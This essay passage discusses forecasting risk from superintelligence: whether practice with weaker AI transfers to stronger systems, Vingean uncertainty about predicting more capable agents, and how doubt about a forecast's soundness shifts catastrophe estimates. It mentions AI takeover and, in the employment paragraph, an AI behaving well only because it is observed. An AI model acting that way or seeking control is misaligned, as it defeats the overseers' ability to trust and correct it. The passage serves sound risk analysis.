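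In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith replies that people do sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in less dangerous conditions that are similar enough. He therefore separates the question of whether there will be a first attempt that people must get right from the question of whether they can learn enough before it. They could face such an attempt and still be able to prepare for it. He also thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever becoming able to take over, though he expects it to be harder to prevent a group of AIs from being able to do so together.

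*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that AI improves continuously, with different skills passing the human level at different times. People can therefore learn from existing systems and use them to defend themselves and to study how to control the next ones. The essay calls the opposing view anti-empirical, because apparently no success with present AI would change its defenders' minds. One commenter replied that gradual change doesn't remove the need to carry lessons from survivable failures to fatal ones.

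This reply leaves out one benefit of gradual progress. If people study each new system before building the next, they only need to transfer what they know across one small step, which is near transfer. The last step is still different, because nobody could learn from a failure there, but it might be small. Its size depends on how much changes between one system and the next, and on whether people have time to learn from each. Gradual progress may not give them that time, just as France had no time to rebuild its defences between one German battalion crossing the Ardennes and the next.

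Several readers of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay thought the disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker AI systems carries over to stronger ones. Nobody in the debate thinks that weaker systems teach people nothing or everything. The researcher Sam Marks thinks the value of practice depends on factors including how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones in the ways that matter. The essay's examples can't settle how much carries over for AI, and neither can the Apollo Moon landing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a middle position, finding that the evidence so far doesn't rule out a problem as hard as the Apollo programme.

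Most of this debate is about whether people can prevent a catastrophe. Practice with weaker AI should be more useful for judging other effects. A country that misjudges how AI will affect office jobs can see its mistake and change its policy. There is also no reason to suspect that employment figures are misleading, whereas an AI might behave well only because it is being observed. People could therefore become fairly good at judging AI's effects on work while remaining bad at judging whether it would try to take control.

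### Predicting something more capable than oneself

People may also struggle to judge superintelligence because it would be more intelligent than they are, regardless of how they learn. In the 1960s the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story. Vinge later described the creation of greater intelligence as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

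*Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to explain the logic. Someone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, and has no machine to help them, must sometimes fail to predict its moves.

This argument doesn't depend on memory, analogies or human bias, so it would apply equally to a Martian, or to a weaker chess program trying to predict a stronger one. The objection about self-application doesn't apply to it either, because it doesn't rely on any experiment with students. But its conclusion is narrow, because it doesn't establish how often the predictions will fail. A weak player might foresee most of a champion's moves and miss only the few that win the game.

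People can also know some things about a more capable agent despite poor transfer. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and the better it played, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue. Before each turn, an observer gives a probability for every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. When Deep Blue makes a surprising move, the observer suspects that the move has an advantage the observer missed, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a mistake.

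Predicting the outcome requires knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. This was simple with Deep Blue, because its programmers gave it the goal of winning and the rules of chess define a win. Perhaps nobody will know a superintelligence's goals as precisely. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that people could still recognise some of what it does. For instance, if they found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, even if they didn't know what the power was for. They could then infer that a capable designer had made the machine, but not whether it was good or bad for them.

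People who know a superintelligence's goal can also predict little about the side effects, because those depend on the method it chooses. If it sets out to end malaria, people could be confident that malaria will end and still have no idea whether it will use a vaccine, alter mosquitoes or drain wetlands. This matters more for the argument from poor transfer than the chess example suggests, because most of the effects people worry about are side effects.

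Prediction is easier in simple, closed situations. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves, so no intelligence can surprise them by playing better. Limiting what a superintelligence can do might therefore make it easier to predict, although it might find possibilities that people had overlooked. People could also use other AI systems to help predict it, but they would have to trust those systems' predictions. On the other hand, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a system no more capable than people can still be unpredictable if it looks for solutions where people find it hard to look, so even an AI well short of superintelligence could surprise them.

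### What doubt about a forecast does to it

Someone who accepts that their judgement may be unreliable can include that doubt in the forecast. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how. When experts calculate the chance of a catastrophe, they really calculate it on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let $t$ be the chance that the argument is sound, $p$ the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and $f$ the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall chance of catastrophe is then

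$$t\,p + (1-t)\,f.$$

Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If the chance that the report is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large medical database if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

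Forecasts about superintelligence warrant much more doubt. Ord and colleagues estimate this doubt by separating an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. For example, someone might be 90% confident in their theory of how AI systems behave, 90% confident that they have applied it properly to superintelligence, and 99% confident in their arithmetic. Their confidence in the whole forecast is then $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.99$, or about 80%.

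Suppose two people each trust their own forecast 80%. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 90%. Both think that the chance would be 25% if their own reasoning turned out to be flawed, which is their fallback. Their overall estimates are

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 5.8\%,$$

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 25\% = 77\%.$$

The optimist now thinks catastrophe is nearly six times as likely as before, and the pessimist puts the chance of survival at 23% instead of 10%. Doubt has moved both towards the fallback, but they still disagree by about 71 percentage points, down from 89.

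Ord and colleagues consider the objection that doubt could just as well lower an estimate as raise it, and agree that this is true in general. Doubt moves an estimate towards a fallback, and almost any fallback is higher than a tiny estimate and lower than a very high one. A forecast that was already 25% would not change.

The fallback makes a large difference to the optimist, as the table shows.

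| Original forecast, trusted 80% | Fallback of 1% | Fallback of 25% | Fallback of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 90% | 72.2% | 77.0% | 82.0% |

None of these fallbacks is neutral. Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but this can't apply to every statement about superintelligence. "It will cause catastrophe", "it will bring great prosperity" and "it will do neither" can't each have a 50% chance, because only one of them can be true. Giving catastrophe 50% leaves the other two outcomes to share the remaining 50%, while Cowen's equal treatment of many scenarios gives catastrophe only a small chance.

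A fallback of 1% or less assumes that catastrophes are rare unless there is a specific reason to expect one. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* objects to the common idea that past disasters imply at least a 1% or 5% chance of an unprecedented one many times larger. If the paper is right, general unease about AI doesn't justify even a fallback of 5%. But this argument relies on comparing superintelligence with past systems, which requires the kind of judgement that someone using a fallback has decided to doubt.

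The optimist and the pessimist also have no reason to share the same fallback, because "my reasoning is flawed" means something different for each. The pessimist's forecast might depend on the claim that capable systems will seek power. If that claim is false, the pessimist might put the remaining risk at 5%, which makes the overall estimate 73%. The optimist might be relying on the claim that people will always be able to switch a system off, and might put the risk at 40% if that claim is false, which makes the overall estimate 8.8%.

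*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* (2026) argues that the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe differs in kind from the probability that a bridge will collapse. Engineers who disagree about a bridge usually agree on what makes bridges fail, so inspections and measurements can bring their estimates together. People who disagree about superintelligence often disagree about what would cause a catastrophe, so the same new evidence may not bring their estimates any closer.

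That is a reason to treat the numbers as rough, but people can't avoid using some estimate, even an unstated one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that experts in risk often have to work with disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government deciding whether to allow a new system is in that position, but it can ask for a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. Arguments about AI tend to share assumptions, so a second one usually helps less than this.

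Trust in the forecast also limits how much the fallback can change the overall estimate. If someone puts 80% trust in a forecast of 1%, even a fallback of 100% raises the overall estimate to only 20.8%. To go higher, they have to trust the forecast less. The evidence on transfer can give them a reason to do that if the forecast relies on lessons from familiar cases, but it doesn't show how much less to trust it. It also doesn't show what the fallback should be, because evidence that a forecast may be wrong doesn't establish what will happen if it is.
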